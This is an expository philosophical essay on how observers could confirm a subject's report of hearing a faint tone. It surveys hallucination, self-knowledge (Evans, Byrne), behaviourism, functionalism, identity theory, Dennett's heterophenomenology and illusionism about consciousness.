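Hallucination is the hardest case for the view that awareness is a relation between a person and a thing. When Ann hallucinates a tone, there is no tone for her to be related to. Dretske answers, without positing an inner object, that she is aware of qualities such as pitch and loudness even though nothing has them.

Werning objects that a list of qualities is too simple. Someone might hallucinate a red square in a green circle, or a red circle in a green square. Both hallucinations involve the same colours and shapes, so they must differ in which colour goes with which shape. Likewise, Ann might hallucinate a loud high tone with a soft low one, or a soft high tone with a loud low one. Werning concludes that hallucinations present objects as well as qualities.

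This is a good objection to Dretske's account, but it doesn't show that there is an inner object. A sentence in a novel can describe a red square in a green circle even though no such shapes exist in the book or in the reader. Ann's brain could similarly represent one tone as loud and another as soft, although neither tone exists.

A more serious worry is that this explanation may also apply to real perception. If a representation in Ann's brain is enough to give her an experience when the loudspeaker is silent, the same representation should be enough when the loudspeaker plays a tone. Her relation to the real tone would then make her claim true but wouldn't explain what her experience is like. Disjunctivists reply that a real perception is a different kind of event from a hallucination, even if the subject can't tell them apart.

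Whoever is right, the silent loudspeaker refutes only Ann's claim about the room. She may retreat to saying, "It seemed to me that there was a tone." The observers can't check this smaller claim by looking at the loudspeaker, so they again have only her brain and her words as evidence.

### How does Ann know that she hears it?

Direct realism also makes it hard to explain how Ann knows she is aware of the tone. On this view, she is aware only of the tone, which would be the same if she were a zombie. Dretske raises this problem and considers several answers that don't work.

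Someone listening to a sound can put in earplugs and notice the difference. Dretske discusses the same idea for vision. When you close your eyes, the newspaper in front of you stays as it was, so the change isn't something you see in the newspaper. Similarly, you can feel the difference between smooth glass and sandpaper, but the difference between feeling the glass and not feeling it has no texture. People certainly know that something changes when they close their eyes, and Dretske asks how they know it.

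Another answer appeals to sensations such as headaches. A zombie can't have a headache, so anyone who has one is not a zombie. Dretske says he used to find this convincing. He replies by defining a "crock" as a rock that you see. Crocks can't exist in a world where you are a zombie, but you can't use them to prove that you aren't one, because a crock looks exactly like a rock. He thinks pain may likewise be a bodily condition that you are aware of. He calls the condition without the awareness protopain. A zombie might have plenty of protopain, so you still need a way to know that what you have is pain.

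The comparison assumes that everything you notice in a pain belongs to the bodily condition. Someone could reply that the hurting belongs to the awareness. Dretske considers a version of this reply in which pain is an awareness of the bodily condition. To be aware of the pain, you would then need to be aware of your own awareness, a kind of awareness that Giustina defends and first-order theorists deny. Dretske adds that calling this "introspection" names the way we know our minds without explaining how it works.

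Werning answers by appealing to imagination. If you imagine a zebra without deciding how many stripes it has, there is no fact about how many it has. Nothing real could be like that, so you can infer that the zebra is only a content of your mind. But a sentence about a zebra can also leave the number of stripes open without mentioning an impossible animal. Even if the inference worked, Ann could use it to learn that she has a mind, but not that she hears this tone.

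### Evans and Byrne

*Perception* (2015), a handout for an MIT seminar on self-knowledge, sets out Dretske's argument in steps. The first premise is that if I know I am seeing something, I must be aware of something that is good evidence that I am seeing it. Gareth Evans and Alex Byrne both propose ways for people to know their own perceptions by attending to the world.

Evans's procedure, as Silins explains it, is to set aside what you know from other sources, judge from perception alone how the world is, and then put "it seems to me as though" in front of the judgement. Suppose you know that a duck on a lake is a decoy. Without that knowledge you would judge that there was a duck, so you can conclude that it looks to you as though there is one. Ann can likewise ignore what the staff have told her about the loudspeaker and ask herself whether there is a tone. If the answer is yes, she can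 say that she seems to hear one.

Evans concluded that someone who knows that she sees a tree is aware of "nothing but a tree". Silins finds it odd to say that she knows she is seeing a tree but isn't aware of seeing it. He suggests reading Evans as denying only that she *perceives* her seeing. On that reading, Ann is aware that she hears the tone, but she doesn't also listen to her hearing.

Byrne turns the idea into a rule. Vision provides a special kind of information, about such things as shape, orientation, depth, shading and movement, and a proposition of this kind can be called a V-proposition. The rule is that if a V-proposition about some object is true, and that object is an F, you should believe that you see an F. Following the rule usually leads to true beliefs, because someone who has such detailed visual information about a duck, for example, normally got it by seeing the duck.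 The rule still looks terrible as an argument, since its premise mentions only the duck, and a duck can be on the lake without your seeing it.

The handout raises the problem of memory. Someone who remembers how the duck looked also has visual information about it, and the rule mustn't lead her to believe that she sees it now. Perhaps she can tell the difference because remembered information is degraded. But if she can recognise fresh visual information as such, vision gives her evidence that she is seeing, and experience is less transparent than Byrne needs it to be. If she can't, nothing seems to stop her from applying the rule to a vivid description she has read.

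In a version for hearing, a screen tells Ann the exact pitch, loudness and direction of the tone. She knows all about the tone, but she shouldn't conclude that she hears it. Byrne can say that the information on the screen is in the wrong form to trigger the rule. Ann doesn't have to notice its form, just as she can understand a sentence without noticing its grammar.

This is a plausible account of how Ann comes to have true beliefs about her hearing, but whether it answers Dretske depends on what knowledge requires. In a footnote that the handout quotes, he denies that a reliably formed belief is enough for knowledge and asks for grounds that indicate the belief is true. If Ann's zombie twin has information in the same form, the twin will follow the same rule and wrongly conclude that she hears the tone, so following the rule doesn't give Ann such grounds.

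Stoljar's *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection* offers a reply that requires neither inner awareness nor a rule of inference. He thinks that believing you are in a conscious state when you are in one is part of being rational, like avoiding obvious contradictions. A rational person who consciously perceives a fox will normally believe that she perceives it if the question matters to her, she can form the belief, and she has no strong evidence against it. He allows exceptions. For example, someone who perceives a thousand-sided figure may not be able to tell by introspection that it doesn't have a thousand and one sides.

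Stoljar's conditions are useful to the laboratory because the staff can check them. They can make sure that Ann cares about the answer, understands the question and has no reason to distrust her ears. A very faint tone may still be an exception, like the thousand-sided figure, if she can't distinguish hearing it from hearing the hum of the lights.

Evans's and Byrne's accounts also suggest an experiment. If Ann reports her hearing by first making a judgement about the room, she can go wrong in that judgement or in the move from "there is a tone" to "I hear it". The staff can test the move by showing her on the screen that a tone is playing while keeping it far too quiet for her ears to respond. If she says she hears it, she has based her report on the screen.

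## Identifying awareness with something observation can find

A direct realist doesn't need an inner copy of the tone, but still has to say which of the tone's effects on Ann amount to hearing it. Several philosophers answer that hearing the tone just is something observers can find, such as a set of dispositions, a causal role or a state of the brain. If they are right, the record contains everything between the tone and Ann's report. Ann's zombie twin is then impossible, because anyone with Ann's record is also aware of the tone.

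### Ryle's dispositions

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the picture of the mind as a private theatre behind a person's behaviour. He argued that many mental words name dispositions. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, not that something is happening inside it. On this view, Ann's awareness of the tone consists in her readiness to say "yes" if asked, hum the right note on request, and look up if the tone stops. Ryle compared people who look for something beyond such dispositions to a visitor who sees the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

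On this view, the staff can confirm or refute Ann's claim by finding out whether she has these dispositions. The record of one afternoon won't show most of them in action, because a disposition concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. But the staff could learn what Ann would do from how her brain works, just as chemists know that a dry sugar lump would dissolve in water.

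Hilary Putnam objected in the 1960s by imagining "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Ryle's defenders can reply that these people would groan if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. That is true, but the definition of pain then includes a wish, and wishing can't be defined in terms of behaviour without referring to beliefs and other wishes. This is probably why behaviourists never produced the definitions that Churchland asked for.

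Another difficulty is that Ann's readiness to say "yes" doesn't seem to cause her to say it. A glass shatters because of its structure, and calling it brittle only tells us that it has some such structure. Ryle himself admitted that something was seriously wrong with his chapter on sensation.

### Whatever plays the role

Functionalists keep Ryle's idea that mental states are a matter of causes and effects, but they put a real state in the middle. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, repeats a remark by the philosopher David Lewis that the view is the heir of logical behaviourism. According to analytic functionalism, the everyday meaning of "aware of the tone" is a kind of job description:

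$$A\iff \exists S\,\big[\text{Ann is in } S \ \wedge\ C(S)\big]$$

Here $C(S)$ means that the tone normally causes $S$, and that $S$ makes Ann say "yes" if she wants to be honest, makes her look up if the tone stops, and so on. The description can mention wishes without being circular because Lewis defined all the mental states together, as one solves several equations for several unknowns at once.

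Suppose neuroscientists find that a certain pattern of activity in Ann's auditory system does this job. Lewis would conclude that this pattern is her awareness of the tone. Other functionalists would say her awareness is the state of having something or other that does the job. Either way, the state that does the job helps cause her report.

The staff confirm Ann's claim by tracing her "yes" back to a state that the tone produced. They refute it by finding that she had decided on her answer before the tone began and that the sound never reached the systems that guide her answers. Ryle's tests might take much longer to show that her claim was false, because a lucky guess and an informed answer can look the same from outside. A functionalist also doesn't have to believe a tape recorder that plays "yes", because its answer can be traced to its causes in the same way.

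### Tomasik's argument

Tomasik (2014), in *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness*, argues for functionalism by asking how people know that they are conscious. He wants to explain both how the networks in a person's brain came to encode the belief "I am conscious", which leads the person to say so, and why the person feels conscious. On his view, consciousness consists of certain operations by which a brain broadcasts information and reflects on itself, so a single process explains both.

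If consciousness instead involves some extra ingredient, Tomasik says that we could know about it only if it affected our brains. Everything it contributed to our knowledge would then come from what it does, and any further, non-functional nature would add nothing to that knowledge. If the ingredient had no effects, the brain could be right about consciousness only by coincidence, an objection Tomasik shares with Yudkowsky.

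He considers the suggestion that people know about consciousness as they know basic rules of logic, perhaps because evolution built the belief in. An animal that reasons well is more likely to survive, so the truth of a logical rule helps to explain why evolution would favour belief in it. An ingredient with no effects can't affect survival, so its existence can't help to explain belief in it in the same way.

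Tomasik makes a good case against inert ingredients, but his case for functionalism is weaker, because a simple explanation of why someone holds a belief needn't make the belief true. Psychologists can explain why people believe in ghosts without supposing that ghosts exist. Someone who accepts Tomasik's account of how people come to believe they are conscious could still conclude that the belief is false, unless they also agree that "conscious" refers to the functional process. Tomasik also grants that applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, to an untestable question is something of a leap of faith.

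Tomasik's question is about being conscious at all, while Ann's claim is about one tone, but the functional account fits her case quite well. A state carrying information about the tone affects the systems that keep track of what she is hearing, and these affect her speech. Tomasik doesn't think she has to reflect on her hearing in order to hear.

### A brain state, as water is H2O

An a posteriori identity theorist agrees that awareness is a physical or functional state, but denies that anyone could learn this from the meaning of the word "aware". People might discover that hearing a faint tone is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as they discovered that water is H2O. Block's example of such a pattern is an oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus.

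Block explains why anyone should accept an identity when a correlation would fit the same observations. Ice floats because H2O molecules form an open lattice as they lose kinetic energy. If cooling, ice and water were only correlated with these molecular facts, we would have explained only how something correlated with cooling makes something correlated with ice float on something correlated with water. Identities explain why ice itself floats on water, so we accept them by inference to the best explanation. The same reasoning applies to Ann. If her awareness is the oscillation, and the oscillation makes her speak, then she speaks because she is aware.

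The staff would then confirm her claim by finding the oscillation when the tone plays. Its absence would refute her claim, however sincere she was.

Tomasik thinks this theory is really property dualism, the view that experiences are non-physical properties of the brain, and he asks how consciousness could inform the brain of its own existence. The identity theorist can answer that the oscillation is already one of the brain events that lead to the report, so it doesn't have to inform the brain of anything extra. Tomasik still has a point, because Ann would go on saying the same things if surgeons replaced the oscillating cells with electronic parts that did the same job. Her belief that she hears the tone therefore doesn't depend on whether an oscillation does that job.

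### Why the identity seems open to doubt

An identity theorist has to explain why it is easy to imagine the oscillation without any hearing, when anyone who understands chemistry finds it hard to imagine H2O without water. The usual explanation appeals to phenomenal concepts, which people use to think about an experience by having it.

Block gives the example of a cramp in his leg. He can think of it as "this sudden involuntary muscle contraction", or he can attend to how it feels and think "this thing in my leg". Both thoughts are about the same cramp. Similarly, people can think about one brain state in scientific terms or in terms of what it is like to have it. Block says that being subjective or objective is a feature of the concepts, not of the property they pick out.

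Balog's *Hard, Harder, Hardest* uses the idea that experiences are parts of beliefs about them to explain why zombies seem conceivable. The concept DOG refers to dogs whatever brain activity realises it. But when Ann attends to the tone's sound and thinks about her experience, the experience itself serves as the "mental ink" of her concept and helps to settle what the concept refers to. The concept of water arguably comes with a description, such as "the clear liquid in lakes", and a chemist can work out that H2O fits it. Ann's concept of her experience has no description that a neuroscientist could check against her brain. So even if hearing the tone is an oscillation, nobody could work that out by reasoning from the concepts alone.

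If Balog is right, people would find zombies, beings physically like us but without consciousness, conceivable whether or not they were possible, so their conceivability is not much evidence either way. Papineau notes that earlier physicalists often insisted that zombies were inconceivable. Physicalists who accept phenomenal concepts don't have to insist on this.

Chalmers, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls the strategy perhaps the most attractive one for a physicalist, but he rejects it because it faces a dilemma. If Ann's zombie twin lacks phenomenal concepts, physical facts don't explain how Ann comes to have them. If the twin has them, the concepts don't explain how Ann knows something about her experience that the twin doesn't. An identity theorist can reply that the twin is impossible, and that she seems to lack something only because we think about Ann's brain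 with two kinds of concept. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Ann has obviously learned something about the tone that isn't in any description of her brain.

Some also doubt whether the explanation works psychologically. A reviewer of Papineau's *Thinking about Consciousness* points out in the London Review of Books that the intuition that mind and brain are distinct doesn't go away when you learn that it comes from having two concepts. That needn't count against Papineau, since many visual illusions persist after people learn how they work. Shea argues, more specifically, that leading accounts require thinking with a phenomenal concept to feel different from thinking with a scientific one, and that existing psychological data undermine this.

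Even if phenomenal concepts are what Balog thinks they are, they don't make Ann's reports infallible. Mckilliam quotes Papineau's claim that when someone judges of a current experience that "it is like *this*", there is no real room for error. But Ann has to put that judgement into words to report it to the staff, and she could make a mistake in doing so.

### Dennett's record of how things seem

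In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) proposes that researchers begin without deciding what experience is. He calls the method heterophenomenology, the description of somebody else's experience. The staff record the sounds Ann makes, interpret them as a claim, and infer that she believes she is aware of a faint tone. They add this belief to a catalogue of how things seem to her. Then they look for what in her brain and surroundings causes things to seem that way. The cause may or may not be what she thinks it is.

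Joseph Levine objected that the data for a theory of consciousness are people's experiences, not just their judgements about them. Dennett replied that if Ann has experiences that she doesn't believe she has, she has no more access to them than the staff do. If she believes she has experiences that she doesn't have, he says, the belief is what needs explaining.

Dennett's method gives people complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is happening inside them. He jokes that if someone ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that the subject believed there was a fire and ask what it was like to believe that.

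Ann's smaller claim, "It seems to me that there is a tone", therefore needs no further confirmation once the staff are satisfied that she means it and has used the right words. They accept or reject her larger claims only when they have a theory. Dennett's example is mental rotation, in which people say they compare two drawings by turning one object round in their minds. Roger Shepard found that they took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation, which supported what they said. But Zenon Pylyshyn and others explained the timing differently, and the dispute went on for decades. Dennett says Shepard wouldn't have needed to run the experiment if researchers had simply trusted the subjects.

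Dennett applies the method to words shown too briefly for people to report. After a flash of "scared", people are more likely to complete "fri" as "fright", though they deny having seen anything before the pattern that covered the word. They may have experienced the word and forgotten it at once, or their brains may have processed it unconsciously. They can't tell which, but Dennett thinks researchers could, using a theory tested on other cases. If, in all other cases, people could pick up this kind of detail only when they were conscious of it, that would be a fairly good reason to say they had been conscious of the word.

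He doesn't count experiences that people don't believe they have as data, but he allows us to infer from a theory that some occurred. His answer to Levine is therefore less damaging to people who believe in experience without access. They can agree that such experiences aren't data and still hope to infer them.

Chalmers prefers to trust reports unless there is a specific reason not to, a policy that the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans argues that third-person accounts can't fully describe the qualities people experience, and that experimenters rely on their own experiences when they study others. Dennett challenged both of them to name an experiment that their policy allowed and his ruled out. Chalmers conceded that there is none and said the difference lies in how one interprets the results.

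The difference is fairly small for Ann's laboratory. Only the staff who follow Chalmers start by assuming that she says "yes" more often when she is aware, but those who follow Dennett can run the same trials. However, the earlier calculation from three measures sorted the trials into two groups without showing in which group Ann was aware. To label the groups, staff who follow Dennett would have to use everyday assumptions about when people are conscious, and Dennett accepts that any theory has to start from assumptions of this kind.

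### Avowals as expressions

All these accounts treat Ann's sentence "I am aware of a faint tone" as a description of herself. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested another way to think about such sentences. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a child who hurts himself and cries. Adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, so he learns to say "It hurts" where he used to cry. The sentence expresses his pain as the crying did, and he doesn't first have to look inward to find it.

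Wittgenstein also imagined that everyone had a box whose contents they called a "beetle", and that nobody could look into anyone else's box. People could still use the word if the boxes held different things, or nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that "pain" gets its public meaning from a private object. It doesn't show that the boxes are empty, so it counts against the intermediary premise only if the sole reason for believing in the hidden item was that the word "pain" seemed to need one to have meaning.

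If "I am in pain" expresses pain as a wince does, one might worry that it can't be true or false, since a wince is neither. But the same words also occur in sentences that express no pain, such as "If I am in pain tomorrow, I'll phone the dentist". And when Ann says "I was in pain yesterday", she says the same thing about yesterday that she would have said then with "I am in pain". Dorit Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* (2004) addresses this by distinguishing the act of saying "I am in pain" from the sentence produced. The act expresses the pain directly, while the sentence means that the speaker is in pain, and is false if she isn't.

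Expressions can also be reliable. If people wince on 60% of the occasions when an injection hurts and on 5% of the others, a wince makes the odds that it hurt twelve times higher. The reliability premise requires only this kind of difference, whether or not Ann inspects anything before she speaks. An expression can still be wrong. A nervous patient may cry "That hurts!" just before the drill touches the tooth. If Ann's "yes" expresses her hearing, the staff confirm it by finding that the hearing produced it, and refute it by finding that only her expectation did.

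The account suits pain better than the tone. People groan in pain before they can talk, but hearing a very faint sound has hardly any natural expression, except perhaps holding still and turning the head. Ann also answers a question after a moment's thought, which is closer to giving evidence than to crying out.

### Do these views change the subject?

Many philosophers will object that the staff still haven't tested whether Ann is aware of the tone. They can find out whether she is ready to answer, whether some state does the right job, and whether her brain oscillates, but all of that might be true of a creature for whom the tone sounded like nothing. On this objection, philosophers who identify awareness with what the staff can find are talking about access consciousness instead. Zahavi makes a similar complaint about heterophenomenology in *Killing The Straw Man, Dennett and Phenomenology*,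 saying that because it is neutral about whether conscious phenomena exist, it strictly studies only reports of them.

Block's best-known example is an artificial body whose "brain" is a billion people communicating by radio. In *Introduction*, a survey of Block's philosophy, Pautz and Stoljar quote his suggestion that this system could be functionally equivalent to a person for an hour. Block says there is "prima facie doubt" that the system would have any experiences. A functionalist can answer that no single neuron hears anything either, and that people may doubt the system only because its parts are large enough to picture. That reply seems fair, but it only removes a reason for saying that the system hears nothing, without giving a reason for saying that it hears.

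The objection is strongest against Ryle and the analytic functionalists, because they make a claim about what "aware" means. If an ordinary speaker can understand all of $C(S)$ and still sensibly ask whether Ann hears anything, their analysis seems to have left something out. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, describes their view as the claim that there is no distinct question about consciousness once we have explained the functions. Tomasik replies that the objection is circular, because only people who already feel that physical processes needn't involve experience find the question sensible. He is right that the two sides start from different intuitions, but a claim about what a word means has to fit what its speakers mean by it, and many of them have the intuition he rejects.

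Shenker (2020), in *Denialism*, offers another defence of Dennett and Churchland. She says their main claim is about knowledge, namely that people's reports about their minds are not reliable. Dennett insists that consciousness exists but "isn't what most people think it is". People who learned that whales aren't fish went on talking about the same animals, and someone can likewise be wrong about their own experience while still talking about it. The comparison helps only if something fixes what people are talking about while they change their minds about it, as pointing at the animals could for whales.

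Identity theorists have the best answer. They agree that the question about hearing differs from the question about the oscillation, and Chalmers doesn't count them among the people who deny this, but they hold that both questions are about the same thing. *Locating Consciousness* objects that a pain can't be a brain state, since a pain exists only for the person who has it and anyone can observe a brain state. If you stare at a flag with green stripes and look away, you see red stripes, but nobody will find anything red in your brain. However, a brain can represent something without containing it, just as a weather forecast can, and staff who understood how Ann's brain represents sounds could still tell by observing it that it was representing a faint tone.

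### Choosing between identities

The same things happen in the laboratory whether Ann's awareness is an oscillation or the job that the oscillation does. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, explains why this problem is general. Researchers look for a material property that is present when people report an experience and absent when they deny it. This test can rule out many candidates. For example, if some brain activity occurs only with stabbing pains, it can't be pain in general. But any physical property that passes the test comes with others. When a certain kind of cell activity is present, so are the pattern of causes and effects it realises and the computations it carries out.

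Call the physical property $N$ and the pattern $F$. Let $I_N$ and $I_F$ be the hypotheses that hearing a tone is $N$ and that it is $F$, and let $X$ now stand for the records of as many people as you like. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(I_N\mid X)}{P(I_F\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid I_N)}{P(X\mid I_F)}\times\frac{P(I_N)}{P(I_F)}$$

If $N$ and $F$ always occur together in humans, both hypotheses predict the same records. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the records don't change the researchers' preference between the hypotheses.

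Building someone who has $F$ without $N$ would not break the tie. Papineau imagines a silicon double with the same causal organisation as a human. When pricked, it says "I am in pain", but its organisation guarantees that it will say this whether or not it feels anything. Similarly, if surgeons gave Ann a silicon auditory cortex, she would tell the staff that the tone sounded just as it had before, whichever hypothesis was true.

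For Ann as she is, the choice makes no difference, since she has $N$ whenever she has $F$. It matters a great deal for other creatures. Balog gives an example with two functional states, one that humans might share with fish and another that they might share with fish and robots:

| If the experience is | Humans can have it | Fish can have it | Robots can have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical state $N$ | Yes | No | No |
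| The functional state $F_1$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| The functional state $F_2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Block tries to choose by asking which identity explains most. He imagines that Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*, matches humans in every causal relation familiar from common sense but differs from them physically in every way that might matter. Identifying pain with the causal role that common sense describes might explain why people in pain say "ouch". But if psychologists found that pain also makes sounds seem higher, that role wouldn't explain it, and there is no good reason why the familiar effects of pain should need a different kind of explanation from the unfamiliar ones.

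We could say instead that pain is either the human brain state or Data's electronic one. Block compares this to calling the hardening of glass a kind of freezing. Water forms a lattice when it freezes and glass hardens without one, so scientists treat them as two processes. Block concludes that we can imagine having good reason to accept a physicalist theory only if it says that all conscious beings share some deep physical property. Data, by definition, shares no such property with us. Block allows that Data may still feel something, because other theories could be true even if nobody could ever have good reason to believe them.

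Some discoveries would still count as evidence about an android. Block imagines finding that the states that play the role of pain in it are of the same physical kind as the states that control the pituitary gland in humans, and we don't feel those states. That would weaken the case for thinking the android was in pain. Brian McLaughlin goes further and says that physical likeness matters more than behaviour. We think babies are conscious although they do very little that adults do, but a robot that behaved just like a baby would give us little reason to think it was conscious. His example shows what people in fact rely on, but an advocate of $F$ can say that babies are also organised much more like adults than their behaviour suggests.

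Papineau concludes that there is nothing to find out, because phenomenal concepts are vague and nothing about Ann's concept of her experience settles whether it refers to $N$ or to $F$. Asking whether the silicon double feels pain would then be like asking whether a man with thinning hair is bald. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) lists several problems with his argument and concludes that it fails. Most people will also find Papineau's conclusion hard to accept, since it seems that the double either suffers or doesn't.

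Balog agrees with them and thinks physicalists can explain how the concept refers to just one of the candidates. On her account, what the concept refers to depends on the experience that realises it and on how the person uses it in thinking. But the brain activity that realises Ann's concept is an instance of both $N$ and $F$, and she would use the concept in the same way whichever it referred to.

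## Denying that there is anything hidden to report

Papineau thinks that nothing settles which of two physical properties Ann's concept of her experience refers to, and Balog thinks it refers to just one of them. Illusionists think it refers to neither. On their view, when Ann attends to her hearing and thinks about its special quality, she is thinking about something that doesn't exist.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares theories of consciousness to the ways we could respond if some people seemed to move objects by thought alone. We could add psychic forces to physics, as dualists add experience to the physical world. We could say that these people really do move objects, but by electromagnetism, as most physicalists say that experience is real but physical. Or we could say that the power is an illusion and try to explain it, as illusionists do with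 phenomenal consciousness. Frankish calls the task of explaining why phenomenal consciousness seems to exist the illusion problem.

### What Ann gets right

Illusionists accept that Ann can hear. Frankish uses "experience" for whatever states the senses directly produce, and he accepts that people have them. So he can agree with Ann when she says "I hear the tone", if she means only that her ears have picked it up and that she can tell. This is a thin claim, and the staff can test it with the loudspeaker, the earplugs and the brain recordings. If she adds that her hearing has a private quality that nobody else could find, she is making a loaded claim, which Frankish thinks is false however carefully she attends to her hearing.

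A physical property of Ann's auditory state, perhaps a very complicated one, prompts the loaded claim. She takes this property for a simple feel when she introspects. Frankish calls such properties quasi-phenomenal, and the record includes them. He borrows a comparison from Nicholas Humphrey, who describes an object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle and an awkward structure from most others. Ann's brain state may likewise seem magical only from her own point of view. As with a visual illusion, learning how the effect is produced needn't make it go away.

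Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They think Ann's hearing does have a felt quality and she is wrong only about its nature, for example in thinking it isn't physical. Frankish doubts that this position is stable, and asks what would be left of the quality if we took away everything private and indescribable about it. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, answers that people can pick out the quality by attending to it and thinking "that sensation", which leaves its nature open.

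But Frankish notes that a believer at a séance can also point and say "that kind of ectoplasm". If she is pointing at cheesecloth, we can say either that ectoplasm turned out to be cheesecloth or that there was no ectoplasm. The dispute between weak illusionists and Frankish may be partly about how much of what Ann believes about the quality has to be true before we say it exists.

Frankish accepts that people are zombies in the technical sense, if all that zombies lack is phenomenal consciousness. He rejects Chalmers's description of a zombie as a being for whom "all is dark inside". Ann's zombie twin represents her own sensory states just as Ann does and is just as convinced that they have a feel. Frankish thinks that anyone who imagines the twin as different from Ann has imagined a creature with different powers of introspection.

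### The meta-problem

The hard problem of consciousness, as Chalmers named it, is to explain why and how processes in the brain give rise to experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) asks why people think there is a hard problem. He thinks everyone has to solve this meta-problem, whether or not they believe in phenomenal consciousness.

People say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". These remarks are behaviour, so it should be possible to explain them, like other behaviour, by what happens in the brain. Chalmers wants an explanation that doesn't mention consciousness, so that both sides can accept it. The explanation he finds most promising is roughly that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own states. The model leaves out the underlying mechanisms, so a complicated process seems to the person to be a simple quality that she knows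 directly.

Ordinary reports such as "I am feeling pain now" and Ann's "yes" fall outside the meta-problem proper. A solution to it would explain why she thinks her hearing couldn't be physical, but not why she reports the tone on one occasion and not on the next. To find that out, the staff would have to examine her ears and auditory cortex.

### The debunking argument

Chalmers believes in phenomenal consciousness, but he says that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist. He sets out what he considers the best kind of argument for illusionism:

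1. What we believe about consciousness has a correct explanation, and this explanation is independent of consciousness itself.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People have used similar arguments against belief in God. If we can explain why people believe in gods without supposing that any exist, their belief seems to be no evidence for gods. The conclusion is only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false, but illusionism is a natural next step.

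Realists, who think phenomenal consciousness exists, can reject premise 1 by denying that anyone could explain the beliefs in neutral terms. In *Disillusioned*, Balog imagines yogis who can tell directly that they are in certain brain states, although these states have no feel and the yogis don't know what they are. She thinks Chalmers's neutral account of introspection fits the yogis as well as it fits us, yet they aren't puzzled. So a full explanation of our puzzlement has to mention something the yogis lack, such as acquaintance with our experiences. She compares this to someone who hates red carnations but likes all other carnations. You can't explain why he says "I don't want this carnation in my house" without mentioning that the carnation is red.

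The yogis don't fit the account as well as Balog claims. According to Chalmers, our brains represent us as being directly aware of simple qualities, whereas the yogis have no idea what their states are like. That difference might explain why only we are puzzled, and an illusionist can describe it without supposing that the qualities exist.

Chalmers also answers premise 1 by holding that an experience can be part of a belief about it, so explaining Ann's words and dispositions doesn't yet explain her belief. Against premise 2, he says that her acquaintance with her experience justifies the belief, whatever caused it. As before, even if these replies help Ann, they don't help observers who have only the record.

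His remaining reply is that "independent" is ambiguous. A neuroscientist could explain Ann's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing only events in her brain. That wouldn't make the belief unjustified, because the table caused those events. Similarly, scientists might explain her belief in consciousness without using the word "consciousness", even though consciousness helped to produce the belief. If her awareness of the tone is an oscillation in her brain, anyone who mentions the oscillation has mentioned her awareness under another name. Chalmers, who isn't a physicalist, suggests that experience might produce the effects of processes that scientists describe in neutral terms.

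This seems the best reply because it protects both what Ann says and what she believes. Epiphenomenalists can't use it, since they think experience does nothing to produce either.

Chalmers admits that the debunking argument leaves some discomfort, and he turns this into a second argument. If we can explain people's intuitions about consciousness independently of consciousness, they could be correct only by coincidence. The other premise is that they wouldn't be correct by coincidence, and the conclusion is that they aren't correct. Neither acquaintance nor beliefs made of experience can answer this, because the argument is about luck rather than justification. Physicalists such as Balog can answer it more easily, because if an experience is a brain state, it is no coincidence that the two occur together.

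Frankish also has an argument that doesn't depend on debunking. He says that if something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. People can check what they see by moving closer or using an instrument, but they can't check introspection by introspecting again. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) replies that physicalists can attribute the apparent gap between brain and experience to the unusual concepts people use to think about experience. She adds that illusionists and dualists both assume that a gap between our ways of thinking about two things is a sign of a gap between the things. She finds it odd that illusionists would sooner doubt experience than this assumption.

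### White's stalemate

White doubts that solving the meta-problem would help us choose between the theories. Suppose Ann says, "I can't see how hearing this could be physical." A dualist can say that a non-physical experience helped cause her to say it. A physicalist realist can say that the experience was a brain state and that she was thinking about it with two kinds of concept. An illusionist can say that she misrepresented a brain state as having a special quality. White argues that we couldn't tell which explanation was right without first solving the hard problem.

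He therefore thinks that debunking shows less than its supporters hope. If two theories explain the same evidence, that is no reason to think either is false. This is fair, but the debunking argument aims to show only that the belief is unjustified, and a belief is poorly justified if its only evidence fits a rival equally well. White answers that realists have other evidence, including introspection. But illusionists claim to explain what people find by introspection too, so introspection can't count as neutral evidence.

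The same problem affects the simplest objection to illusionism, which is that people obviously feel pain sometimes. Chalmers relies on this objection, and White, who sympathises with him, says it begs the question. Illusionists deny that anyone feels pain in the phenomenal sense, and they have an account of why it seems obvious that people do. If all three theories predict Ann's words equally well, people will choose between them by how probable they found each one beforehand. But theories that can all explain her words may not explain them equally well. Epiphenomenalists, for example, need bridging laws that happen to match Ann's experiences to her words, and the other two theories don't.

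### Nature or culture

Illusionists disagree about where the loaded judgements come from. Humphrey thinks natural selection produced the illusion because it makes people value their lives and engage more deeply with the world. In *Soft-Wired Illusionism vs. the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2020), Balmer calls this kind of view hard-wired illusionism and argues that soft-wired illusionism is more plausible. On the soft-wired view, the judgements are cultural and express a flawed theory of consciousness that people have learned from others.

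Balmer objects that the meta-problem leaves out the soft-wired view, because researchers who work on the problem look for psychological mechanisms and their evolutionary origins. He thinks even if we knew the history of the theory and the mechanisms by which people express it, we wouldn't know what is wrong with it. Similarly, a historian could explain how astrology spread without finding the mistake in it.

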